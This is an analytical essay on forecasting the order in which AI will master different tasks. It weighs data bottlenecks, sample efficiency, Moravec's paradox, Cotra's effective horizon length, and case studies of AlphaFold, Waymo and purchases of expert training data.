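Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that developers have improved their models mostly by buying data for one skill at a time. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking rubrics and explain their reasoning. He points to job advertisements from the data suppliers Mercor and Surge for people to polish Word files or draft securities filings. He says that a pretrained model, unlike an educated person, needs a hundred teachers to learn one more programming language.

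The advertisements show that developers buy such data, but not how well their models would do without it. To test that, a developer would have to leave out the expert examples for one skill and measure how far the model fell behind, and Patel cites no such experiment. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions on a wide range of subjects from fairly few human demonstrations, but its work was far below a professional standard, so both claims may be true. Transfer may be enough to make a model a passable beginner in many fields, while professional work may still require examples from the field.

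Patel also infers that data is important from how quickly open models catch up. Epoch AI puts their lag at about four months, and he reasons that rivals can collect data from a model's public answers but can't copy its secret training methods. This is suggestive, but competitors could also catch up by reading published research or hiring one another's staff.

His better-supported argument concerns sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. He puts the gap in language data between leading models and people at "close to a million fold", although his own figures allow a ratio as low as 50,000. He considers three objections:

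- Evolution might have done the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes.
- People also learn from sight and sound. He replies that blind and deaf people develop the same general intelligence with much less sensory data.
- Larger models need less data. He calculates from the Chinchilla law that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less.

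The last calculation still holds with the corrected constants, though the saving falls from about 8.5 times to about 7, compared with a model that divides its compute optimally between weights and text. But the calculation applies to training from scratch. When a pretrained model learns a new domain, the formula in "Scaling Laws for Transfer" (Hernandez et al.) has no such ceiling, because the amount of data transferred keeps growing with model size. Nobody knows how far that trend continues.

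Patel's driving example is weaker. He says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience are counted. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. The Waymo study covers 447,000 hours of driving, which is only about five times as much. Tesla's 250 million miles, at 30 miles an hour, are about 90 times as much, although the company has probably recorded much more since 2023. The gap is far larger if only the 20 hours of lessons count, so the teenager's advantage may be mostly transfer from childhood.

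In its essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought answers an argument similar to Patel's. It accepts that trained networks generalise badly, but argues that the algorithms that train them generalise well, as AlphaZero's did in chess and Go. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do should then work in most jobs. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would produce about 300 years of experience in a job. Patel and Forethought mostly agree about today's models, and both expect AI companies to try to automate research to find a better algorithm.

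Patel thinks AI can do a lot of office work despite its poor sample efficiency. A company can afford to train a model very wastefully on a common task because it can spread the cost over billions of uses. On this view, AI will master common, repetitive tasks before those where workers keep facing unfamiliar problems.

### What transfer does to the order

The transfer formula shows how the order could change. Suppose a model with a billion weights is pretrained on text and then learns four imaginary domains. Two are as closely related to that text as Python is, with $k = 19{,}000$. The other two are more distant, with $k = 1{,}900$. All four have the same exponents.

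| Imaginary domain | Own data, in characters | Own data plus transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related, plentiful data | 100 million | 1.48 billion |
| Closely related, scarce data | 1 million | 602 million |
| Distant, plentiful data | 100 million | 238 million |
| Distant, scarce data | 1 million | 61 million |

Transfer gives every domain more effective data, so AI should master them all sooner. The hundredfold difference in data between the two closely related domains shrinks to a factor of about 2.5. The closely related domain with scarce data also ends up with more effective data than the distant domain, which has a hundred times as much data of its own. A forecaster who counted only each domain's own data would put those two in the wrong order.

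The real pattern will be less tidy, because domains can interfere with one another in a small model, as languages do, and they differ in how much effective data they need. A forecast should still count data from related domains toward each domain's total, at a discount measured before anyone knows the result. The last domains AI masters are then likely to be those that have few recordings and resemble little in the training data, such as writing in a language with almost no published text or handling soft or fragile objects by touch.

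## What does the human brain suggest about which tasks are hard for AI?

Children learn to handle soft and fragile objects by touch within a few years, but AI may master this skill late. The task is therefore possible with the amount of computation a brain performs, a few years of experience and a good enough way of learning. Forecasters have used the brain as an example to estimate what AI needs and to argue about which tasks will be hardest for it.

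### How much computation a brain does

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, starts from the brain's 100 trillion or so synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals to one another. He treats each firing of a synapse as roughly equivalent to one step of arithmetic in an artificial network, and assumes that a synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average:

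$$10^{14}\ \text{synapses} \times (1\ \text{to}\ 100)\ \text{firings per second} = 10^{14}\ \text{to}\ 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

One Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, has processing power similar to the human brain's. A person lives through about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so the brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. Training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, near the bottom of that range.

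The estimate is rough. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report from the foundation Open Philanthropy, cites a firing rate of only 0.1 to 2 times a second, but up to ten times as many synapses. Those figures give 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra's central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ FLOP over a billion seconds, which is the middle of Erdil's range.

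In his 2025 essay on forecasting, Erdil lists four conditions that he thinks are together enough for a neural network to perform any cognitive task a person can:

- The network can use 10¹⁵ FLOP per second when it runs.
- Its training can use 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Its training algorithm is much smaller than 100 megabytes, and finding that algorithm by something like evolution takes much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP.
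- It has as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.

He thinks only the algorithm is still missing for most tasks. It is less certain that robots have the data they need. Generalist AI's recordings of manipulation cover more hours than a twenty-year-old has been awake, but they may not capture what a hand feels.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because a developer with a worse algorithm can make up for it with more data or compute. Professional players of the computer game StarCraft, for example, train for a few years, whereas Cotra reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar program trained on 400,000 years of play.

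Erdil also estimates the chance that researchers will find a good enough algorithm by 2030. He assumes that the search will take somewhere between the compute developers have already spent, which he puts at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a ceiling based on how much useful computation evolution could physically have done. He considers every tenfold increase within that range equally likely to be the one that succeeds. There are 15 to 19 tenfold increases in the range, and he expects total spending to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of them:

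$$\frac{3}{19} \approx 16\% \qquad\qquad \frac{3}{15} = 20\%$$

His "around 20%" is therefore the top of the range. He halves it to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true chance should be significantly higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm. The chance also depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling is the roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra estimates all animal brains have done since the first neurons, the chance before halving is 20% to 27%.

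More seriously, compute spent on training ordinary models may not bring researchers closer to the brain's algorithm the way evolution's trials did. The calculation also gives a single probability for all tasks, since the same brain folds towels and proves theorems. To predict the order in which AI will master tasks, Erdil needs a reason to think the brain's algorithms are better at some tasks than others.

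### What evolution could have passed on

Evolution could have given people ready-made skills or good ways of learning them. Erdil argues that it mostly gave them ways of learning, because the genome is too small to store the brain's weights. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record:

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{9} \times 2\ \text{bits}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}} = 750\ \text{megabytes}$$

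Cotra puts the human genome at 750 megabytes, while Erdil gives 400 megabytes. Patel's 3 gigabytes would follow from storing each base pair as a whole byte. Recording the strengths of 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, about 130,000 times as much as 750 megabytes, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body.

Erdil concludes that genes can specify only the brain's general design, its learning algorithm and some basic instincts, and that experience sets the individual connections. On this view, evolution is comparable to designing a neural network rather than training it.

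Babies may still be born with some knowledge, since a short set of instructions can produce a large, regular structure. Cotra suggests that this may include some grasp of faces, the edges of objects and simple physics. Such a head start would help a child learn to pick up a cup more than it would help her learn algebra.

### From Moravec's paradox to an order

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, since perception and movement draw on a billion years of experience, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People are such "prodigious olympians" at seeing and moving that they don't notice how difficult these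 tasks are.

Erdil thinks age alone can't explain the pattern. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that natural selection must also have rewarded improvement strongly, and an animal gains little from communicating well if the others communicate badly. His argument has three premises:

1. AI's algorithms are furthest behind people's on tasks for which evolution gave people very efficient ones.
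2. Evolution did that for skills that are old and that strongly affected survival and reproduction.
3. People differ little from one another in those skills.

Erdil illustrates the third premise with metabolism. Nobody's genes make their metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but he thinks genes could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. He concludes that AI should automate a task earlier if the gap between the median person and the best people is wider after equal training. Plentiful data should make automation earlier still, so a forecaster could combine the size of the gap and the amount of data into an index.

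On this basis Erdil expected AI to take over software engineering, digital art, parts of senior management and abstract reasoning in science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He thought working in person would not by itself protect jobs that take little dexterity, such as those of teachers and pharmacists.

The second premise relies on natural selection being slow. Even in a laboratory, bacteria can take hundreds of generations to become mostly resistant to an antibiotic. The premise also assumes that evolution kept finding better designs for old skills instead of reaching the best one early. Erdil's evidence for this is that AI still performs poorly at some of these skills. He admits this isn't decisive, and using it as evidence makes the argument partly circular, because AI's poor performance is what the argument is supposed to explain.

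### Narayanan's objections

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox altogether in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He points out that nobody has tested it. A test would rate a broad sample of tasks by how hard they are for people and for AI, then check whether the two ratings run in opposite directions. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which come from only two of the four possible combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. The examples in this table are his.

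| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging the brightness of an image, noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices |

Suppose 100 tasks are split evenly into four groups: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Knowing how hard a task is for people then doesn't help predict how hard it is for AI. But if researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 50 show a perfect inverse relationship. The essay *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* reaches a similar conclusion, that the two kinds of difficulty are uncorrelated rather than opposite.

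This objection weakens the popular version of the paradox more than it does Erdil's argument. Erdil claims only that difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with difficulty for AI. He also ranks only tasks that people can do, which excludes reliably predicting share prices. Noughts and crosses does show a limit of his argument, because almost every adult can learn to play it perfectly, yet it was trivial to automate. People can differ little at a task because evolution perfected the skill or because the task is simple. Wide variation in human skill therefore predicts early mastery by AI better than narrow variation predicts late mastery.

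Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, which in the 1970s used formal rules to plan how to stack blocks. These programs worked in small, closed settings but broke down on real problems, because open-ended reasoning takes common sense. Human reasoning builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and Narayanan suspects reasoning can't be learned without that foundation. If so, AI would struggle with law or scientific research for some of the same reasons it struggles with housework.

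The evidence on this is mixed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned contest mathematics without a body or a camera, so some reasoning doesn't need them. But contest problems are closed tasks with known answers. Narayanan suggests that a lack of verifiers and of knowledge about the world may be what limits AI on open-ended work. If so, data and feedback would explain the order in which AI masters tasks, without reference to evolution. He considered expert reasoning in open-ended fields "still very much unsolved", a judgement about the systems of early 2026 that may soon be out of date.

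Computer vision is his best counterexample to Moravec's paradox. Recognising objects is a very old skill in evolutionary terms, and researchers used to cite it as an example of the paradox. Performance jumped around 2012, when they began training neural networks on graphics chips, using ideas that mostly dated from before Moravec's book. Programs matched average human accuracy on ImageNet photographs in 2015, seven years before InstructGPT, although sight is far older than language. A defender of the paradox can reasonably reply that ImageNet supplied plenty of labelled pictures, but that would mean data can outweigh evolutionary age.

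Language also fits poorly with the first two premises. GPT-3 trained on far more text than a person hears by the age of twenty, so people seem to have a large algorithmic advantage in language too, even though language is evolutionarily recent. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-3 also learned more facts than any one person knows. The claim that people learn more efficiently than current AI holds despite these objections, but the idea that their advantage is greatest in old skills, while plausible, still lacks independent evidence.

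### Testing variation on chess, sport and surgery

Chess fits Erdil's third premise. The best players almost always beat ordinary ones, and programs overtook the champions in 1997. But chess also has exact rules and a perfect verifier, so a forecaster who knew nothing about evolution could have made the same prediction.

Sport fits the premise less well. In the comments on Erdil's essay, one reader pointed out that hardly anyone could reach the level of an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player, however hard they trained. Muscle control evolved long ago, so the premise implies that people should differ little in it. Another reader replied that walking and running are old skills, but gymnastics and basketball are not. The fastest marathon took about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. A chess novice given 4.5 times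 as much thinking time as a champion would still lose.

The marathon comparison is ingenious, but using it to defend the premise requires first deciding which sports count as old. A forecaster who already knows which skills are old gains little by measuring variation. Some of the variation in sport also comes from differences in people's bodies rather than their brains, such as height in basketball.

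Erdil expects AI to master surgery late because surgery takes dexterity. The rule that AI masters a task early when human performance varies widely gives no clear prediction here. Comparing a surgeon with the median person would mostly measure medical training, so a forecaster has to compare surgeons of equal experience. If their results differ widely, the rule predicts early automation, which contradicts Erdil's forecast. But the differences might come from deciding when to operate rather than from skill with a scalpel, so the forecaster would have to measure variation in each part of the job separately.

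It is also very hard to hold training time equal across skills. A twenty-year-old has had more than 100,000 waking hours to practise moving, and hardly anyone has spent a tenth of that on chess. People may move about equally well simply because they have all practised for so long. Erdil acknowledges that the rule doesn't always work and treats it as one signal among many.

### Effective horizon length

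Cotra's report adds a property of the task itself, the effective horizon length. This is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model's weights has made the model better or worse. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds. The French AI safety centre CeSIA explains that, for a language model, one subjective second is the time it takes to process the three or four words a person reads in a second. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, while running a company may not give it for years.

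Cotra estimates training compute as

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the compute the model uses per subjective second, $H$ is the effective horizon length and $P$ is the number of weights. The last part, $KP^{\alpha}$, is the number of horizons of experience that training takes. She sets $K$ at 1,700 and $\alpha$ at 0.8.

One of her examples is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game in an hour, the time she assumes a person takes. With 3 billion weights and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, it would need about 65 billion horizons of experience. The table changes only the delay for this model. The costs are based on her optimistic 2020 price of one dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP.

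| Feedback arrives after | Training compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | $65,000 |
| 1 hour | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $230 million |
| 30 days | 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $170 billion |

Training takes about a fiftieth of GPT-3's compute if feedback arrives after a second, and about 53,000 times GPT-3's compute if it arrives after a month. The second figure assumes the model keeps working throughout the month. If it makes one decision and then waits for the result, as when a company places an advertisement and counts the sales, the delay adds time but little compute.

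Cotra thought the most valuable AI might need very long horizons. In evolution, feedback on whether a change made an animal better at learning took about a generation, so training an AI to learn as efficiently as a person might involve similarly slow feedback. But she listed ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour that usually leads to good results, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. Skills can also carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty, and it made up for its mediocre strategy with fast tactics.

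The average horizon depends heavily on the mix of skills a task needs. Suppose 80% of training goes to one-second skills, 80% of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is then 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years.

Predictions based on horizon length sometimes conflict with those based on evolutionary age. Cotra classed tying knots, painting and folding in factories as short-horizon work, along with customer service and routine coding. Erdil's argument implies that AI will master dextrous work late. Folding a towel gives feedback within minutes, yet household robots still often fail at such chores. Cotra claimed only that a model could learn such work with modest compute if the data or a simulator existed, and household robots are short of data. Conversely, feedback in senior management is slow,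 but Erdil expects AI to take over parts of it early.

### What later evidence adds

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses Cotra's idea to explain why AI models do better on short tasks than on long ones. It attributes the difference to developers training mostly on short tasks, which take few resources to run and are easy to grade.

METR's time horizons have nevertheless grown quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) observes that models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching those that take a day. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa, a main author on METR's original study, put the growth at about sixfold in nine months. He stresses that a time horizon is not how long a model can work alone.

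A time horizon is also different from Cotra's effective horizon, because a long software project with good tests can give feedback every few seconds. Greenblatt of Redwood Research predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on the easily checked kind of software task he had studied. He expected a horizon of only hours or days at 90% reliability. If he is right about the 50% figure, slow feedback is a greater obstacle than task length.

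The size of the penalty for slow feedback is uncertain. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* argues that reinforcement learning should have one because estimates of which way to adjust the weights get noisier as the horizon lengthens, so training needs proportionally more attempts. A reader's comment on the paper suggests the exponent $\alpha$ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6. Across that range, the compute for a model with 3 billion weights changes by a factor of about two trillion. But every row of the table changes equally, so the ranking of tasks stays the same.

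Cotra herself moved towards shorter horizons. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the potential of short-horizon training as one reason to expect powerful AI sooner.

Astral Codex Ten blames most of the error in her original forecast on algorithms. She assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's later figures imply that efficiency tripled each year. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold. Her estimate relied mainly on image classification, where the compute needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. Later research found that the apparent pace of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. A forecaster who uses the brain to estimate how much compute each domain requires therefore also has to estimate how fast researchers will lower each requirement.

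## What does expert effort add, and where does it go?

Algorithms improve because researchers work on them, and that research is only one kind of expert effort. Four kinds help AI master a domain:

- Labelling and demonstrations: experts say what each example shows, or do the task themselves so that a model can imitate them, as InstructGPT's contractors did. An hour of this work produces only so many examples.
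- Tasks with checkers: experts write a problem and a way to score attempts at it. Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem.
- Benchmarks: experts assemble a test that every research group can use. A benchmark needn't supply any training data, but it shows researchers which methods work and gives them something to compete over.
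- Research on methods suited to the domain: researchers build what they know about a subject into the model, so that it needs less data.

A company can get more demonstrations and checkers by hiring more experts. Research is less predictable, because hiring twice as many researchers may not produce a good idea any sooner. Two domains can therefore be at very different stages even after a billion dollars of effort has gone into each.

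### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape helps explain what the protein does. Biologists know the amino-acid sequences of billions of proteins, but finding the shape of one in a laboratory takes months to years. They had found the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins by the time *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described a program that predicts the shape from the sequence. If each protein took one person a year, that is about 100,000 years of skilled work.

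Laboratories deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive founded in 1971. It held 250,441 entries in March 2026, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Reaches a New Milestone* (2026), and laboratories submitted more than 20,000 structures in 2025 alone. RCSB PDB, which runs the archive's American data centre, estimates in *Impact* that regenerating a structure costs $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing today's archive would cost about $25 billion, while RCSB PDB's published total is more than $23 billion, up from $12 billion in a 2017 analysis by Rutgers University. The centre depends on public grants, so it benefits from a high estimate, and the cost per structure varies widely between easy and hard proteins.

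Biologists also built a benchmark that is hard to cheat on. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has given research groups the sequences of proteins whose shapes nobody has yet published. The groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with laboratory results. The first sixteen rounds used 1,300 targets, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026). Determining those structures at $100,000 each would have cost $130 million, about half a percent of the whole archive's cost.

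Predictions improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and difficult proteins stayed out of reach, as *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* recounts. Researchers thus had a good benchmark and a growing archive for two decades without solving the problem. Accuracy jumped in 2018 and again in 2020, when DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2. The usual measure of error is

$$\text{r.m.s.d.} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^{2}}$$

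where $d_i$ is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the $i$-th of $n$ points along the chain, after an assessor lines up the two shapes. Counting the best-fitting 95% of each chain, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On 3,144 chains published after its training data ended, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, so the contest result was not a fluke.

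Jumper and colleagues built biology and geometry into the network. Along with the sequence of the target protein, it receives sequences of related proteins. When two amino acids touch, a change in one often comes with a matching change in the other, so positions that change together across related proteins are probably close in the folded shape. The network also keeps a record of how each pair of amino acids relates, and updates it in groups of three. For any three amino acids $i$, $j$ and $k$, the distances between them must satisfy

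$$d_{ij} \le d_{ik} + d_{kj}$$

If $i$ is close to $k$ and $k$ is close to $j$, then $i$ can't be far from $j$. The design biases the network toward outputs that follow this rule, so the network doesn't have to learn it from examples alone.

Some of what the team knew about proteins didn't help. The network can break the protein's chain while it works, so that it can adjust every part at once. A final physics-based correction removes impossible bonds but doesn't make the predicted shape more accurate.

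AlphaFold 2 also produced some of its own training data. DeepMind used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 sequences, then trained a new network on the predictions with the highest confidence scores and the laboratory structures together. This improved accuracy considerably. But the first network had to learn from laboratory structures. A computer could not generate these, unlike AlphaZero's chess games, so knowledge that reduced the need for data was much more useful than in chess.

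AlphaFold's remaining weaknesses also reflect its data. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* notes that the model often does badly on proteins with no known relatives and on highly variable ones such as antibodies.

### Self-driving cars

AlphaFold estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, so a biologist can ignore the doubtful parts. A driverless car has to keep driving through a doubtful stretch of road or find a safe way to stop. Developers have worked hard on self-driving cars for a long time, but the cars must make very few errors, and developers have too few examples of rare situations.

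Google began its self-driving project in 2009, renamed it Waymo in 2016, and put its first cars without an attendant on the streets of Phoenix in 2020, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Waymo Attacks Tesla With $16 Billion Bank Account* (2026). A witness in Waymo's lawsuit against Uber testified that developing three trade secrets over seven years cost at least $1.1 billion, Pulse reports. Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* counted more than $80 billion of investment across the industry by 2017. Plunkett Research's *Self-Driving, Autonomous Cars Receive Massive Investments in Research and Development Worldwide* puts the total by 2025 at about $100 billion. The two estimates must cover different things, since the difference between them leaves only about $20 billion for eight busy years. Brookings, for example, included takeovers of start-ups.

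Money did not guarantee success. General Motors spent billions on its Cruise project before abandoning it in December 2024. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, though that valuation reflects investors' expectations of its earnings rather than how well its cars drive.

Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By November 2026 it operated in 15 American cities. In California alone, its cars completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, which matters if the definition of human-level driving includes cost.

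By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts include crashes that were other people's fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
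| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but from public crash reports that others can check. Its estimate of human drivers' injury crashes adjusts for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

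Deaths are much harder to judge because they are so rare. In a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a car would have to drive to prove itself. If people cause $p$ deaths per mile, a car has to drive $n$ miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p}$$

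At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that comes to 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but its comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. It has also changed its software since its early miles, so those miles are weaker evidence about its current cars.

The comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo suspended freeway service in other states too.

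Nobody was hurt in the construction zone. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already tried to fix the problem by recalling nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar errors. It had also recalled about 3,000 in December 2025 because some passed stopped school buses, and in May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Even a very large set of recordings may barely cover such rare situations. Meanwhile, Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Seventeen years of effort have produced a car that injures fewer people than human drivers do on ordinary streets in certain cities, but that can't yet be trusted near freeway roadworks.

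### What AI developers buy from experts

Developers of language models now pay experts to produce data for training AI, which was not the aim of the biologists who filled the Protein Data Bank. Patel says the companies that supply expert examples and training environments earn "billions a year" and will soon earn tens of billions. He gives no source or breakdown, so this is only a rough guide to scale. It also excludes what developers spend on their own staff and on the computing for each attempt. If suppliers earn $5 billion a year, developers would pay them as much in about five years as it would cost to replace the Protein Data Bank, mostly for data that stays private.

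The known purchases are mostly in well-paid office work:

- Law: realistic reviews of companies before a merger.
- Consulting: templates for market research.
- Finance: the bankers' financial models that OpenAI reportedly paid for under the name Project Mercury.
- Software: practice tasks that the start-up Mechanize builds from real programs.

Forethought reports that data suppliers such as Scale AI have moved from using crowds of ordinary workers to using professionally qualified experts. The evidence comes from job advertisements and news reports, so it doesn't show how spending is divided among fields. It does suggest that developers choose work that many firms need and that people already do on a computer. Forecasters could watch such advertisements for early signs of which skills will improve next.

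### Why effort is hard to use as a predictor

Developers put effort into domains where they expect to make money and where they think AI can succeed. If AI then masters those domains early, the effort may have caused the success, or the domains may have been easy all along. Suppose a domain's tractability is $T$, the effort it attracts is $E$ and the progress AI makes is $P$:

$$E = cT + u \qquad\qquad P = aE + bT$$

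Here $a$ is the true effect of effort, and $u$ is effort that comes for reasons unrelated to tractability. A forecaster who compares domains and draws a straight line through effort and progress will find a slope of

$$a + bc\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If $c = 1$ and $T$ and $u$ vary equally, the slope is $a + b/2$, so effort would seem to speed up progress even if $a$ were zero.

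The opposite bias is also possible. Driving has received tens of billions of dollars partly because it remained unsolved, whereas spending on an easy problem can stop once a program solves it. Total spending therefore partly reflects how hard a domain is. A fairer comparison would count the effort spent on each domain up to the same date, before AI had mastered any of them.

Researchers' habits distort effort further. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets 26,691 machine-learning papers used, mainly between 2015 and 2020. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

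$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

where $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses. A score of 0 means that papers used every dataset equally, and 1 that they all used the same one. After a correction for small samples, the median for a task in 2020 was 0.60. A task with ten datasets would score 0.60 if their shares of use were 42%, 20%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 4%, 4%, 2%, 2% and 2%.

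Concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task, though it rose less in language research. In most tasks, most papers borrowed datasets that researchers had made for something else. Incentives explain much of this, because a good score on a well-known benchmark helps a paper get published, while building a new dataset is slow and earns less credit. A domain can therefore attract effort because it already has a famous dataset, and scores on that dataset may rise faster than skill at the work. Narayanan complains of a similar bias, that researchers mostly discuss the tasks that interest them. The figures above predate the widespread use of general-purpose assistants.

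To separate effort from tractability, a forecaster needs examples of $u$, the effort that experts make for reasons unrelated to tractability. The Protein Data Bank comes close, because biologists founded it decades before deep learning could use it and so can't have been responding to AI's prospects. But it is only one case, and it is famous because AlphaFold succeeded. A fair study would also look for large archives that scientists built for their own purposes and that never led to a comparable advance.

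A prize could provide another test. Suppose a family funds a prize for diagnosing a rare disease because a relative died of it. Their choice doesn't depend on how easily AI could learn the diagnosis. The forecaster would have to compare diseases with a prize to diseases without one. Comparing them by number of entrants would be misleading, because entrants prefer contests they think they can win. A foundation could run a better test by listing twenty neglected domains and paying for expert data in ten of them, chosen at random. If AI then improved faster in those ten, the expert effort would be the likely cause.

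### Could AI make the data itself?

If AI could do the experts' work of making data, a domain's share of human effort would matter much less. Forethought thinks this is likely, at least for AI research. Its argument starts from what it calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the quality of the best data that developers can get from human experts and from things people have built, such as complex software. Developers have so far improved their data mainly by discarding poor examples and hiring better experts. These methods bring the data closer to the ceiling, but copying humans can't take it any higher.

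Forethought believes AI can go further for three reasons. Setting a hard problem and checking the answers is easier than solving it, so AI can write useful practice tasks. A model can think for a long time to produce a better demonstration than usual, and the next model can learn from it. And AI research happens inside AI companies, so they can see where their systems do badly and make data to correct those weaknesses.

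Forethought accepts that progress above the ceiling will be slower, but expects each improvement to be slowed by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. This conclusion depends on the proportion staying constant, which Forethought argues for but can't yet demonstrate. If the improvements took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 18 months and progress wouldn't accelerate.

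The strongest doubt is about the stage before that. Forethought observes that what models learn through reinforcement learning still carries over poorly to other tasks. If that continues, people will have to build data for most parts of AI research, one skill at a time, before AI is good enough to take over. Forethought concedes that this could cause a significant delay.

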